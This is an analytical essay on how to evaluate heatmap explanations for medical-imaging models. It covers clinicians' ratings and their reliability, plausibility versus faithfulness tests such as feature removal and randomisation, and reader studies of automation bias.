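Averaging reduces errors that differ between raters but leaves any bias they share. Suppose real differences in quality contribute 1 to the variance of scores, a shared liking for smooth heatmaps contributes 1, and individual reactions contribute 2. Without the shared liking, ICC(2,1) would be 1/3, or 0.33. With it, ICC(2,1) rises to 2/4, or 0.50, because anything the raters have in common counts as a real difference between heatmaps. The mean of 21 raters' scores would have a reliability of 0.95, yet almost half of its variance would come from the shared liking for smoothness.

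Both retinal rankings could reflect a shared preference of this kind, and a panel of 200 clinicians with the same preference would rank the methods in the same order. Singh and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation, which came second, acts as an edge detector and does not reveal how the model decides. Clinicians look for the edges of swellings and deposits in these scans, so all 14 may have liked a method that draws edges. Maliagkani and colleagues think the clinicians in the later study preferred TRAST because its heatmaps were broader than those of Grad-CAM++ and had fewer stray patches.

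A larger panel cannot correct for asking the wrong question. Scores for visual quality, for example, don't show whether the highlighting fits the model's diagnosis, however many people give them. When Maliagkani and colleagues screened their 12 candidate methods, two raters scored visual quality and whether the colour stayed on the retina. The best version of CGFM came second with an average of 3.20, ahead of Grad-CAM++ on 3.04. When the 21 specialists instead rated how well the highlighting matched the model's diagnosis, CGFM came last. The raters had also changed, so the new question may not fully explain the drop.

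A panel's mean rating can also be a score that no clinician gave. If ten clinicians rate a heatmap 4 and ten rate it 0, the mean is 2. Adding raters who are split the same way will make the mean more precise, but it still won't show that the raters disagree.

Something similar happened in the 2021 study with a method called Saliency, whose ratings clustered around 3.25 and 1.75. Singh and colleagues considered it less suitable than integrated gradients even though its median was higher. They attribute the two clusters to Saliency covering the diseased area well in some scans and missing it in others. A graph of all the ratings together can't distinguish this from disagreement between clinicians, so researchers need to plot the scores for each scan separately. If every scan has both high and low scores, the clinicians disagree. If some scans have mostly high scores and others mostly low ones,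 the method is inconsistent.

### Several questions, one impression

Researchers often ask several questions about each explanation, hoping to measure several qualities. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested how distinct the answers are for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a model to give a different output. The 167 participants were members of the public, and the explanations were tables about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, so the results may not hold for clinicians and heatmaps.

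Participants answered five questions about each explanation on a four-point scale: whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to a set of questions are, was 0.88. It is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha and is closely related to the Spearman–Brown formula, with questions in place of raters. For five questions, an alpha of 0.88 implies an average correlation of about 0.6 between pairs of questions.

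Liedeker and colleagues also calculated the first principal component, which is the single weighted combination of the five answers that accounts for the most variation. It accounted for 74.1% of the variation, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the five questions had been unrelated.

The researchers conclude that the five questions all measure one thing, perceived quality, and they average the answers into a single score. The data are also consistent with participants forming a general impression and answering every question from it. The accuracy question makes this more plausible because it is about the prediction, not the explanation. Participants may have liked an explanation more when they agreed with the model's answer.

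If clinicians answer from a general impression, a heatmap's scores for clinical relevance, usefulness and trust may all reflect the same opinion. Different average scores don't rule this out. In the blood-cell study, relevance averaged 4.3 and sufficiency 3.6, but if every heatmap scored 0.7 lower for sufficiency, the heatmaps would still rank in the same order on both questions. A better check is to include heatmaps that should score high on one question and low on another. For instance, a heatmap that sharply highlights a chest drain should score low for matching the radiologist's judgement but high for helping to expose an error. If both scores are low, the raters are probably answering from a general impression.

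High agreement between questions also doesn't imply high agreement between people. Each explanation had about 24 raters, yet Liedeker and colleagues describe the reliability of the averages as modest and that of individual ratings as low. They don't give the values. If the averages had a reliability of 0.7, for example, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.09.

### Designing a panel whose mean can be interpreted

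Researchers can estimate how far clinicians agree only if the clinicians score some of the same images, though each clinician doesn't have to score them all. Liedeker and colleagues divided 85 explanations into 20 overlapping batches of 12, so that each explanation appeared in two or three batches on average and each participant needed only about 15 minutes. Ten Hove and colleagues warn against analysing such incomplete designs as if every rater had scored every item.

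Each clinician should also score some heatmaps twice, because the repeats show whether a study needs more clinicians or more scores from each one. In the worked example, averaging two scores from each clinician would halve the variance due to inconsistency (0.25) but would not change the variance due to stable differences of opinion (0.42), which only adding clinicians would reduce.

The statistical model should treat the raters as random, meaning as a sample from a larger group. Treating them as fixed limits the conclusions to the people who took part. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that this is rarely, if ever, appropriate, since researchers almost always want to know what other raters would say. A study that ranks methods should also treat its scans as random, because its conclusions are meant to apply to other scans.

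The reliability and the gap between methods need confidence intervals. The p-value of 0.010 for TRAST against Grad-CAM++ shows that the specialists' preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large it is. With an interval of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a 0-to-4 scale, a hospital can decide whether the difference justifies changing its software.

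## Whether ratings show that a heatmap is faithful to the model

A panel of clinicians can show which heatmaps clinicians prefer, but it can't directly determine which ones match the model's behaviour, because the raters see only an image, an overlay and usually a prediction.

### Four cases behind one rating

A quality rating depends on which part of the image the model used and whether the heatmap shows that part, but the rater cannot see either. The table gives the ratings we would expect from careful clinicians who score how well a heatmap matches their own judgement.

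| | The heatmap shows what the model used | The heatmap shows something else |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the lesion | It marks the lesion: high rating | It marks healthy tissue: low rating |
| The model used a wrong region | It marks the wrong region: low rating | High rating if it happens to mark the lesion, low if it marks another wrong region |

A high rating can come from a sound model with a faithful heatmap or from a bad model with a misleading one. A low rating can come from a sound model with a misleading heatmap or from a bad model with a faithful one. Wang and Wang (2022) set out the same four combinations in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. They conclude that any score based on plausibility unfairly penalizes a faithful heatmap when the model works in an implausible way.

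Wang and Wang illustrate this with an untrained image network, VGG-16, whose random weights labelled 0.102% of ordinary photographs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. They then altered each photograph, in ways too small for people to notice, until the network gave the right label. Its accuracy rose to 99.956%. Grad-CAM heatmaps for these correct predictions looked much less sensible than those for a trained network, which picked out the objects precisely. A rater would probably blame Grad-CAM. But the untrained network had never learned to recognize the objects, so there is no reason to expect its predictions to depend on them, and the odd heatmaps may have been accurate.

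"Wrong region" in the table also means wrong according to current medical knowledge. Jin and colleagues point out that a faithful heatmap that contradicts doctors' expectations may reveal a sign of disease they didn't know about, though it would still get a low rating.

### What ratings do track

Ratings do partly track where the disease is. Researchers can check this with a localisation score, which measures how well a heatmap fits a region that an expert has marked. Jin and colleagues compared two such scores with neurosurgeons' average ratings of heatmaps for brain tumours. The simpler one, feature portion (FP), is the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside the marked tumour:

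FP = Σᵢ 1(Lᵢ > 0) Sᵢ / Σᵢ Sᵢ

Sᵢ is the heatmap's value at location i, and 1(Lᵢ > 0) is 1 inside the expert's outline and 0 outside it. If a heatmap's values add up to 200 and 120 of that lies inside the tumour, FP is 0.6. Colour outside the tumour lowers FP, but leaving part of the tumour uncoloured does not.

The other score, modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), takes account of the four MRI sequences in each scan:

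MSFI = Σₘ φₘ FPₘ / Σₘ φₘ

FPₘ is the feature portion on sequence m, and φₘ is how much that sequence contributes to the model's accuracy. Jin and colleagues calculated φₘ, known as the Shapley value, by measuring the model's accuracy with every possible combination of sequences and averaging the gain from adding sequence m. With only two sequences, for example, accuracy might be 0.50 with neither, 0.80 with the contrast sequence alone, 0.60 with FLAIR alone and 0.85 with both. Adding the contrast sequence raises accuracy by 0.30 if it is added first and by 0.25 if it is added after FLAIR, so its φ is the average, 0.275. For FLAIR the gains are 0.10 and 0.05, so its φ is 0.075.

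MSFI is a weighted average like those the three imaginary surgeons used earlier, but its weights come from the model. The heatmap in that example had 20% of its colour inside the tumour on the contrast sequence and 90% on FLAIR. Its MSFI would be 0.20 for a model that relied only on the contrast sequence and 0.90 for one that relied only on FLAIR.

However, MSFI doesn't measure how a heatmap divides its colour between sequences, because each FPₘ is a share of the colour on its own sequence. A heatmap could put nearly all its colour on a sequence the model doesn't use and still score 1, as long as the rest fell inside the tumour on the sequence the model does use.

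Across 55 heatmaps, the surgeons' average ratings correlated at 0.57 with FP (95% confidence interval roughly 0.36 to 0.73) and 0.59 with MSFI (roughly 0.39 to 0.74). With so few heatmaps, these results don't show that MSFI predicts ratings better. Each score accounts for about a third of the variation in the average ratings. The true correlations are probably somewhat higher, because disagreement between the surgeons adds noise to the averages. If the averages had a reliability of 0.8, the correlation with MSFI would be 0.66 without that noise.

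Agreement between clinicians' ratings and an expert's outline is not evidence that the heatmaps were faithful to the model. Both measure what people expect a heatmap to highlight, and the outline doesn't depend on the model.

### Low overlap, good classifiers

Heatmaps have long scored poorly on localisation in medical images. Elangovan and Ting describe a 2022 benchmark, the first to compare chest X-ray heatmaps with radiologists' markings. All seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, were significantly worse than radiologists at locating findings, and the gap varied by finding.

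More recent models still have this problem. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, compared heatmaps for retinal photographs with experts' outlines of diabetic damage. They measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas), which is 1 for a perfect match. The mean was about 0.13, yet the best models had an AUC of 0.92 on photographs from a dataset they had not trained on.

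A low score like this can mean that the model relied on something other than the damage, that the attribution method misplaced the colour, or that the heatmap was too coarse. The networks process each photograph in square patches at least 14 pixels wide. If a lesion covers 20 pixels within one 14-by-14 patch and the heatmap colours exactly that patch, the Dice coefficient is (2 × 20) / (20 + 196), or 0.19. Verma and colleagues regard overlap as evidence of where the colour falls and say it doesn't establish faithfulness.

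Wang and Wang show that a localisation score can change greatly while a model's answers stay the same. They used a simple model that recognises handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results, so each pixel's contribution is known exactly. In every test image, the pixel that contributed most fell on the digit, giving a score of 100% on the Pointing Game, which checks only the heatmap's highest point. The researchers then changed the weights so that the top left corner contributed most, and equally for all ten digits. The model gave the same answers as before, with 79.51% accuracy, but its Pointing Game score fell to 0%.

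The heatmap was exact both times. We could object that the corner raised every digit's score equally, so it didn't affect which digit the model chose. A heatmap of what distinguished a 7 from a 1 would leave the corner out. "What the model used" can therefore mean what raised the score or what decided the answer, and researchers studying faithfulness have to choose between them.

### Expert scores and overlap for the same heatmaps

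Ruengchaijatuporn, Chatnuntawech and colleagues (2022) collected both ratings and overlap scores in *An explainable self-attention deep neural network for detecting mild cognitive impairment*. Their networks screened for early cognitive decline using three drawings that each person made on a tablet: a clock, a copy of a cube, and a trail joining numbers and letters in order. One network's heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM. The other network used self-attention, in which it learned how much weight to give each part of an image, and those weights were used to make its heatmaps.

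A neurologist and two neuropsychologists saw the two heatmaps side by side, in random left-right order. They scored each heatmap from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted their experience and knowledge.

| Expert | Grad-CAM network | Self-attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 2.87 |

The self-attention heatmaps also overlapped more with the drawings and with the abnormal lines that a clinician had confirmed, such as clock hands pointing to the wrong time, so the ratings and the overlap scores favoured the same network. Ruengchaijatuporn and colleagues note that overlap is a loose measure, because the highlighted pixels could move at random inside the outline without lowering the score.

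We can't tell from this comparison which attribution method was better, because the networks differed as well as the heatmaps. The self-attention network may have given more weight to the abnormal lines, or its heatmaps may have looked neater. Applying Grad-CAM to both networks would have helped separate these explanations.

The preferred heatmaps may also not explain the diagnosis, because the researchers computed them by multiplying the attention weights from successive layers, without using the diagnosis. A drawing would get the same heatmap whether the network's last step classified it as "impaired" or "healthy". The heatmap can show which parts of the drawing the network combined, but not which of them counted towards impairment. An expert who saw a misplaced clock hand in bright colour would naturally assume that the hand had counted towards impairment.

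### Removing what the heatmap marks

Researchers need to use the model to test whether a heatmap is faithful. The most common test is feature removal, which deletes parts of the image in the order the heatmap ranks them, from most to least important. If the ranking is correct, the model's performance should drop quickly.

Jin and colleagues did this for 16 attribution methods on the brain-tumour model. They blanked out the highest-ranked parts of every test scan, measured the model's accuracy, blanked out more, and continued until nothing was left. The area under the resulting curve (AUPC) is small if accuracy falls early. They then shuffled each heatmap's values at random, repeated the whole procedure 15 times with shuffled heatmaps, and took the difference:

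ΔAUPC = AUPC(shuffled heatmap) − AUPC(real heatmap)

The invented example below shows the model's accuracy as more of each scan disappears.

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Heatmap's order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

ΔAUPC is 0.35, and a heatmap no better than chance would score about 0. The shuffled baseline matters because some attribution methods colour far more of the image than others, and removing more of an image does more damage regardless of the order of removal.

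On the tumour model, scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.53. Jin and colleagues also tested 12 of the methods on a model that detects tears of the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. All 12 scored between −0.05 and 0, so none ranked the parts of a knee scan better than chance. A method's rank on one task did not predict its rank on the other.

Critics object that a scan with holes in it may fall outside the range of data the model learned from, which distorts the measurement (*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, 2021). Accuracy might fall because the altered image is unlike the training data, even if the holes cover nothing important. Wang and Wang found that VGG-16's performance on ordinary photographs fell faster when they masked pixels in random order than when they masked them in Grad-CAM's order. Taken literally, the test would therefore rate a random heatmap as more faithful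 than Grad-CAM.

A likely reason is that random masking removes specks scattered across the whole image, while masking guided by a Grad-CAM heatmap removes one solid patch. If specks disturb a network more than patches do, the shuffled baseline that Jin and colleagues used would have the same bias against coarse heatmaps. They acknowledge two other weaknesses: the test treats each part of an image as independent, although neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, and researchers have not agreed on what should replace the masked pixels.

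One remedy, called ROAR, trains a new model on images with the marked parts already removed, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar to it. Elangovan and Ting report that many popular heatmap methods did no better than random under ROAR. But the retrained model is not the one the heatmap was meant to explain.

### Adding pixels and taking them away

Researchers can also add pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest-ranked, to get an insertion score, which should be high. Removing pixels from the full image gives a deletion score, which should be low. In *Applicability study of AI attribution methods for ophthalmic image classification*, Yavari, Schmoll and colleagues (2026) calculated both scores for three attribution methods and compared them with a visual inspection of the heatmaps.

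The two scores can rank the same method differently. When Yavari and colleagues checked their software on 50 everyday photographs, DeepLIFT had the worst insertion score (0.088, against 0.265 and 0.312 for the other two methods) and the best deletion score (0.023, against 0.038 and 0.034). This could happen if DeepLIFT highlights scattered pixels, because removing a few of them spoils a photograph, but many must be added before it becomes recognisable.

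On retinal images, heatmaps with good scores did not reliably mark clinically meaningful structures. The two newer methods, AGI and AttEXplore, had similar scores, but AttEXplore marked disease more consistently. The scores were also less informative for healthy eyes, where the evidence is the absence of abnormalities across the whole image.

Rating heatmaps one at a time can hide how little they change with disease. Yavari and colleagues expected a healthy eye's heatmap to spread colour evenly over the retina, and DeepLIFT's came closest. But its heatmap for an eye with diabetic damage was almost identical. A clinician who rated only the healthy eye might have given DeepLIFT the highest score.

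### Images with a known answer

Researchers can also build a task in which they know what the model relies on. Jin and colleagues generated artificial brain scans with round tumours for lower-grade gliomas and irregular ones for high-grade gliomas. On the contrast sequence, the tumour's shape always matched the correct grade. On FLAIR it matched 70% of the time, and the other two sequences contained no information about the grade.

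The model could have learned to use either sequence, or both. To find out, the researchers made two test sets in which the sequences contradicted each other. When the contrast sequence had the correct shape and FLAIR had the wrong one, the model's accuracy was 99%. When only FLAIR had the correct shape, accuracy was 0%. So the model relied on the contrast sequence, and a faithful heatmap should mark the tumour there.

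Jin and colleagues scored the heatmaps with MSFI, this time giving all the weight to the contrast sequence. Because they knew what the model relied on, the score tested faithfulness. Guided backpropagation scored highest, at 0.49, followed by its combination with Grad-CAM at 0.42. None of the other 14 methods scored above 0.23.

A weaker version of this idea works with ordinary photographs. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arranged four photographs in a square, two of which showed the class being explained. They then measured how much of the heatmap's positive value fell on those two. The test assumes that the model can tell the classes apart and that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of it. It can't show whether the heatmap marks the right part of a photograph.

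Tests on artificial scans give a clearer answer to a narrower question. Jin and colleagues say it is unknown how well the results carry over to real patients, where both the scans and the models are different.

### Scrambling the model

The randomisation test checks whether a heatmap depends on what the model learned. Researchers replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap again. If it looks much the same, it can't explain anything the model learned.

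Elangovan and Ting credit this kind of check to a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues. They say it showed that some methods, including guided backpropagation, act as edge detectors, independent of the model's weights and training data. Wang and Wang note that an edge detector could do well on the Pointing Game while giving no information about the model.

Yet guided backpropagation had the best score on the artificial brain scans and tied for the best score on feature removal. These results can all be right. The artificial tumours differed in shape, so the information about grade lay in their outlines, which an edge detector highlights. The edges of a real tumour may also matter to a model. A method can therefore mark the right place for a reason unrelated to the model, but it would then mark the wrong place for a model that had learned to use other features.

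Fresz and colleagues say that failing a randomisation test reveals a problem, but passing one isn't enough to justify full trust. They also mention the criticism that such general tests may introduce a selection bias.

The randomisation test would be easy to combine with ratings. Clinicians could rate heatmaps from a trained model and from a scrambled copy without knowing which was which. If a method's heatmaps scored just as high with the scrambled copy, the raters would be responding to the image and the drawing style rather than to anything the model had learned.

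### Sixteen methods on the same tumours

Jin and colleagues' results allow a comparison of plausibility with faithfulness across many methods. The comparison uses MSFI instead of ratings because surgeons could not rate every heatmap. The table gives six of the 16 methods. The MSFI values are medians for scans that the model graded correctly. "Sequence importance" is the rank correlation between how much colour a heatmap puts on each sequence and that sequence's contribution to the model's accuracy.

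| Method | MSFI on real scans | Feature removal | Sequence importance | Artificial scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.22 | Not applicable | 0.02 |

DeepLIFT has the highest MSFI but one of the lowest scores for feature removal, while LIME shows the opposite pattern. Across all 16 methods, the Spearman correlation between the two measures, calculated from the published (rounded) values, is 0.01. The plausibility of a method's heatmaps therefore did not help predict how the method did when the marked regions were removed. With only 16 methods, however, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

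For the artificial scans, the same calculation gives a very different result, a correlation of 0.86 between a method's MSFI on real scans and its score on artificial ones. This suggests that plausible methods are also faithful, but the correlation may reflect the heatmaps' style more than their faithfulness. Both scores use the same formula, which rewards colour inside a tumour, so a method that tends to draw compact marks around bright, sharp-edged objects would do well on both, whatever the model was doing.

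The faithfulness tests rank the methods differently, so which of these correlations to believe depends on which test measures faithfulness. Jin and colleagues found essentially no relationship between a method's rank on the artificial scans and its rank for feature removal (Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was −0.05) or for sequence importance (0.08). SmoothGrad, for example, ranks sequences better than any other method but is one of the worst on artificial scans. Elangovan and Ting describe a larger benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 measures, in which conflicts between the measures made the rankings unreliable.

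Computed tests, like raters, need to be checked. Fresz and colleagues treat each test image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and use Krippendorff's alpha to see whether different images produce the same ranking. A high alpha would mean the ranking is likely to hold for new images, but Fresz and colleagues stress that a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing.

Because MSFI accounts for only about a third of the variation in surgeons' ratings, the surgeons might have ranked the 16 methods differently. Gradient is the one method that can be roughly compared with real ratings. Surgeons rated it fairly highly in the pilot, but it scored 0.09 for feature removal in the later study, lower than every method but one. This is consistent with the low correlation but adds little evidence for it, because the pilot was small.

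### Implausible heatmaps as warnings

Once an attribution method is reasonably faithful, plausibility is useful because clinicians can treat an odd heatmap as a warning that the model relied on the wrong thing.

How reliably a low rating warns that the model relied on a wrong region depends on how often the heatmap correctly shows what the model used. Suppose 100 of 1,000 predictions rely on a wrong region, and clinicians give a low rating whenever a heatmap misses the lesion. In this example, a heatmap that is wrong about the model misses the lesion if the model used it and marks the lesion if the model didn't.

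| Heatmaps that show what the model used | Low ratings | Low ratings where the model used a wrong region |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| 95% | 140 | 95 (68%) |
| 99% | 108 | 99 (92%) |

Even at 80%, the model is wrong in 31% of the cases with low ratings, compared with 10% of all cases. A method that always marked the lesion would receive 1,000 high ratings, which would give no warning of the model's errors. It would also rank first in any comparison of average ratings.

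Jin and colleagues tested for this property, informative plausibility, by comparing the MSFI of heatmaps for right and wrong predictions. The table gives the medians, with 95% confidence intervals for the wrong predictions.

| Task and method | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, occlusion | 0.55 | 0.24 (0.14–0.44) |
| Tumour, feature ablation | 0.70 | 0.48 (0.29–0.67) |
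| Tumour, DeepLIFT | 0.83 | 0.75 (0.55–0.81) |
| Tumour, guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.76 (0.57–0.82) |
| Knee, occlusion | 0.20 | 0.20 (0.19–0.21) |
| Knee, guided backpropagation | 0.25 | 0.25 (0.25–0.27) |

Occlusion had the clearest difference in scores between right and wrong predictions, followed by feature ablation, which also works by removing parts of the image. Six of the 16 methods had significantly higher scores for right predictions on the tumour task. None did on the knee task, which is unsurprising because the heatmaps had failed the removal test there.

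Jin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all the methods failed on both tasks. Even for occlusion, the scores for right and wrong predictions largely overlapped, so a clinician could seldom tell from one heatmap whether the prediction was right. High-grade tumours also had higher MSFI than lower-grade ones, and this had exaggerated some of the differences between right and wrong predictions. When the researchers analysed each predicted grade separately, only occlusion and feature ablation still showed a difference, and only for high-grade predictions.

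The evidence for those two is also weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers pooled predictions from five similar models on the same patients, so one unusual scan could count up to five times. Occlusion's MSFI also correlated at 0.60 with the probability the model gave its prediction. An odd occlusion heatmap may therefore partly reflect the model's uncertainty, which a clinician could read directly from the probability. Jin and colleagues suspect that this is true of heatmaps in general, and that they are better at showing information the model already contains than at showing whether its prediction is right.

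Tumour grading is a hard test of whether heatmaps can warn of wrong predictions, because a model can use the right part of the image and still predict the wrong grade. A model that mistakes a lower-grade glioma for a high-grade one has probably still used the tumour. If so, a faithful heatmap would mark the tumour whether the prediction was right or wrong. Warnings should work better where errors come from using the wrong part of the image, as when a classifier detects a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung. The chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues also found no useful separation between right and wrong predictions, but it used a crude measure of plausibility, so it leaves this possibility open.

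### Should anyone aim for plausible heatmaps?

Many researchers treat plausibility as a requirement for a medical heatmap, for good clinical reasons. Yavari and colleagues warn that heatmaps that highlight irrelevant areas could endanger patients and erode doctors' trust. Verma and colleagues argue that a heatmap's agreement with known disease can help validate a model and find its errors. The neurosurgeons Jin and colleagues interviewed accepted that a model might not use exactly the features they would, but did not want its features to stray too far from clinical knowledge.

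Jin and colleagues deliberately did not make plausibility a goal in itself in their guidelines. They think it may be dangerous to choose or tune an attribution method on plausibility alone, because the resulting method could make wrong predictions look convincing. Their guidelines require a method to pass tests of faithfulness before its designers check whether plausibility separates right predictions from wrong ones.

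*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. It argues that people ask for an explanation to understand how the model reached its decision, while a system designed for plausibility is meant to persuade them that the decision was correct. These aims conflict most when the decision is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg say that in their courtroom example, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

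Doctors can reasonably want a model to rely on the tumour, but that is a requirement for the model, not the heatmap. Wang and Wang argue that a mismatch between a heatmap and medical knowledge should count against the model, and that heatmaps are meant to expose such mismatches. Developers who respond to low ratings by improving the model's training are addressing the problem in the model, whereas switching to an attribution method whose heatmaps look better to doctors would raise the ratings just as well without changing the model.

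Even within the tumour study, the best heatmap method depends on the criterion. A developer who wanted the most plausible heatmaps would pick DeepLIFT. One who relied on feature removal would pick guided backpropagation, unless its results on the randomisation test ruled it out. One who wanted warnings of wrong predictions would pick occlusion, although its average score was unremarkable and each heatmap took about half an hour to compute.

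Clinicians' ratings could be more useful for this choice if researchers collected them for models with known faults. For example, a team could train one classifier on X-rays in which a chest drain reveals the diagnosis and another on X-rays without drains. The team could then use altered images to confirm what each classifier relies on, and ask radiologists to rate heatmaps from both without telling them which is which. A faithful method should get clearly lower ratings for the faulty classifier. If a method's ratings were equally high for both, its heatmaps would not be showing the fault.

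## Whether ratings show that a heatmap helps clinicians

The pathologists in the blood-cell study by Mehmood and colleagues mostly rated the heatmaps as useful in clinical work. These opinions may well be right, but confirming them would require comparing diagnoses made with and without the heatmaps.

### How to test usefulness

The usual test is a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose cases for which the researchers already know the answer. A complete one has three conditions: no AI, the model's prediction alone, and the prediction with a heatmap. This gives two differences:

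gain from the prediction = accuracy with the prediction alone − accuracy with no AI

gain from the heatmap = accuracy with prediction and heatmap − accuracy with the prediction alone

The heatmap's effect is the difference between clinicians' accuracy with the prediction and heatmap and their accuracy with the prediction alone. A model that is more accurate than its users will usually raise their accuracy with or without a heatmap, so researchers who compare only the full system with no AI may credit the heatmap with a gain that came from the prediction.

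If all clinicians read the same scans unaided, then with the prediction, then with the heatmap, they may do better with the heatmap partly because they are seeing the scans for the third time. Researchers can avoid this by using different images in each condition and shuffling the order of the conditions.

The test must also include cases where the model is wrong, and the results for those cases must be reported separately. In the invented example below, clinicians perform slightly better with a heatmap when the model is right and much worse with one when the model is wrong.

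| Clinicians' accuracy | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is right | 90% | 92% |
| When the model is wrong | 50% | 35% |
| Overall, if 10% of predictions are wrong | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Overall, if 30% of predictions are wrong | 78.0% | 74.9% |

With 10% wrong predictions, the heatmap appears to help a little. With 30%, the same heatmap clearly does harm.

This heatmap increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. A clinician who agrees with a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement by itself doesn't show automation bias. Suppose 30% of radiologists miss a small pneumothorax unaided, and 50% miss it when the model wrongly reports a clear lung. The extra 20 percentage points are automation bias. If 60% miss it when the wrong report comes with a heatmap, the heatmap has added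 another 10 points.

For answers on a numeric scale, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. Suppose a fetus is 205 days old, a clinician estimates 210, and the model estimates 230. If the clinician then changes the estimate to 220, that is over-reliance, because the model's estimate was worse than the clinician's. Ignoring a better estimate from the model is under-reliance.

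### Fifty-one studies

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (May 2026), Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. The review covers papers up to November 2025. The studies had between 1 and 118 participants, with a median of 10. In 21 of them, researchers collected opinions or expert visual checks but did not measure any change in diagnosis.

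Ud Din and colleagues rated 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, 25% at moderate risk and 15% at low risk. The published counts of 31, 13 and 8 add up to 52, so one of them must be wrong. The 60% is partly due to a rule that any study with fewer than ten clinicians counted as high-risk, however well it was designed.

The table shows the results of studies that measured each outcome explicitly, for example with a rating scale or a comparison of diagnoses.

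| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived clinical utility | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Clinicians almost always considered the explanations useful, but only two of six studies found that explanations made them safer. Counting positive studies is weak evidence, though, because each study counts equally, whether it had 5 clinicians or 97 and whether the effect was large or tiny. Small studies can also miss a real benefit. If explanations did improve diagnosis but each of the 34 studies had only a 40% chance of detecting the improvement, about 14 would be positive and 20 would not.

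"Positive" also means something different in each row. For preference, it means that clinicians clearly preferred one explanation to another, which they could do even if neither helped. For diagnostic decisions, it can mean that clinicians did better with a prediction and an explanation than with no AI, so the prediction alone may account for the improvement.

The rows also cover different sets of studies, so the difference between 20 of 22 and 2 of 6 could be due to which studies measured each outcome. Only four studies explicitly measured both perceived utility and safety. In three of them, clinicians found the explanations useful, and the safety results were positive in one, mixed in another and negative in the third. The fourth had mixed results for utility and negative results for safety. Four studies are too few to establish a pattern, but in this group favourable ratings did not always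 accompany positive safety results.

The counts cover all types of explanation, not only heatmaps. Thirty-seven of the 51 studies tested attribution methods, while others tested similar past cases, counterfactuals or clinical concepts. Both positive safety results came from explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think. One study gave clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar cases.

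Only two of the six safety studies clearly used heatmaps. In one, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate with colour overlays than with the prediction alone. In the other, by Rezaeian and colleagues (2025), 28 clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as the explanations grew more detailed.

The remaining negative result is hard to interpret because Ud Din and colleagues describe it inconsistently. Ten clinicians followed the model's predictions 86% of the time, but the paper gives this in one place as the rate for deliberately wrong predictions and in another as the rate across all explanation formats. The rate would be alarming if it covered only wrong predictions, but reasonable if it covered all predictions and the model was usually right.

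*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, the mammogram study with hand-drawn heatmaps, is a larger experiment that supports the doubts about heatmaps. Ninety-two radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left the study out of their counts because people, not an algorithm, had made the explanations.

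### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

*Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, reports a trial with all three conditions. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each graded the tumours on 25 MRI scans, with help from a model that was 88.0% accurate. In a preprint of the trial, Jin and Fatehi say that they chose SmoothGrad from 16 attribution methods because of its computed scores for faithfulness. The trial therefore did not test a heatmap that surgeons had rated highly.

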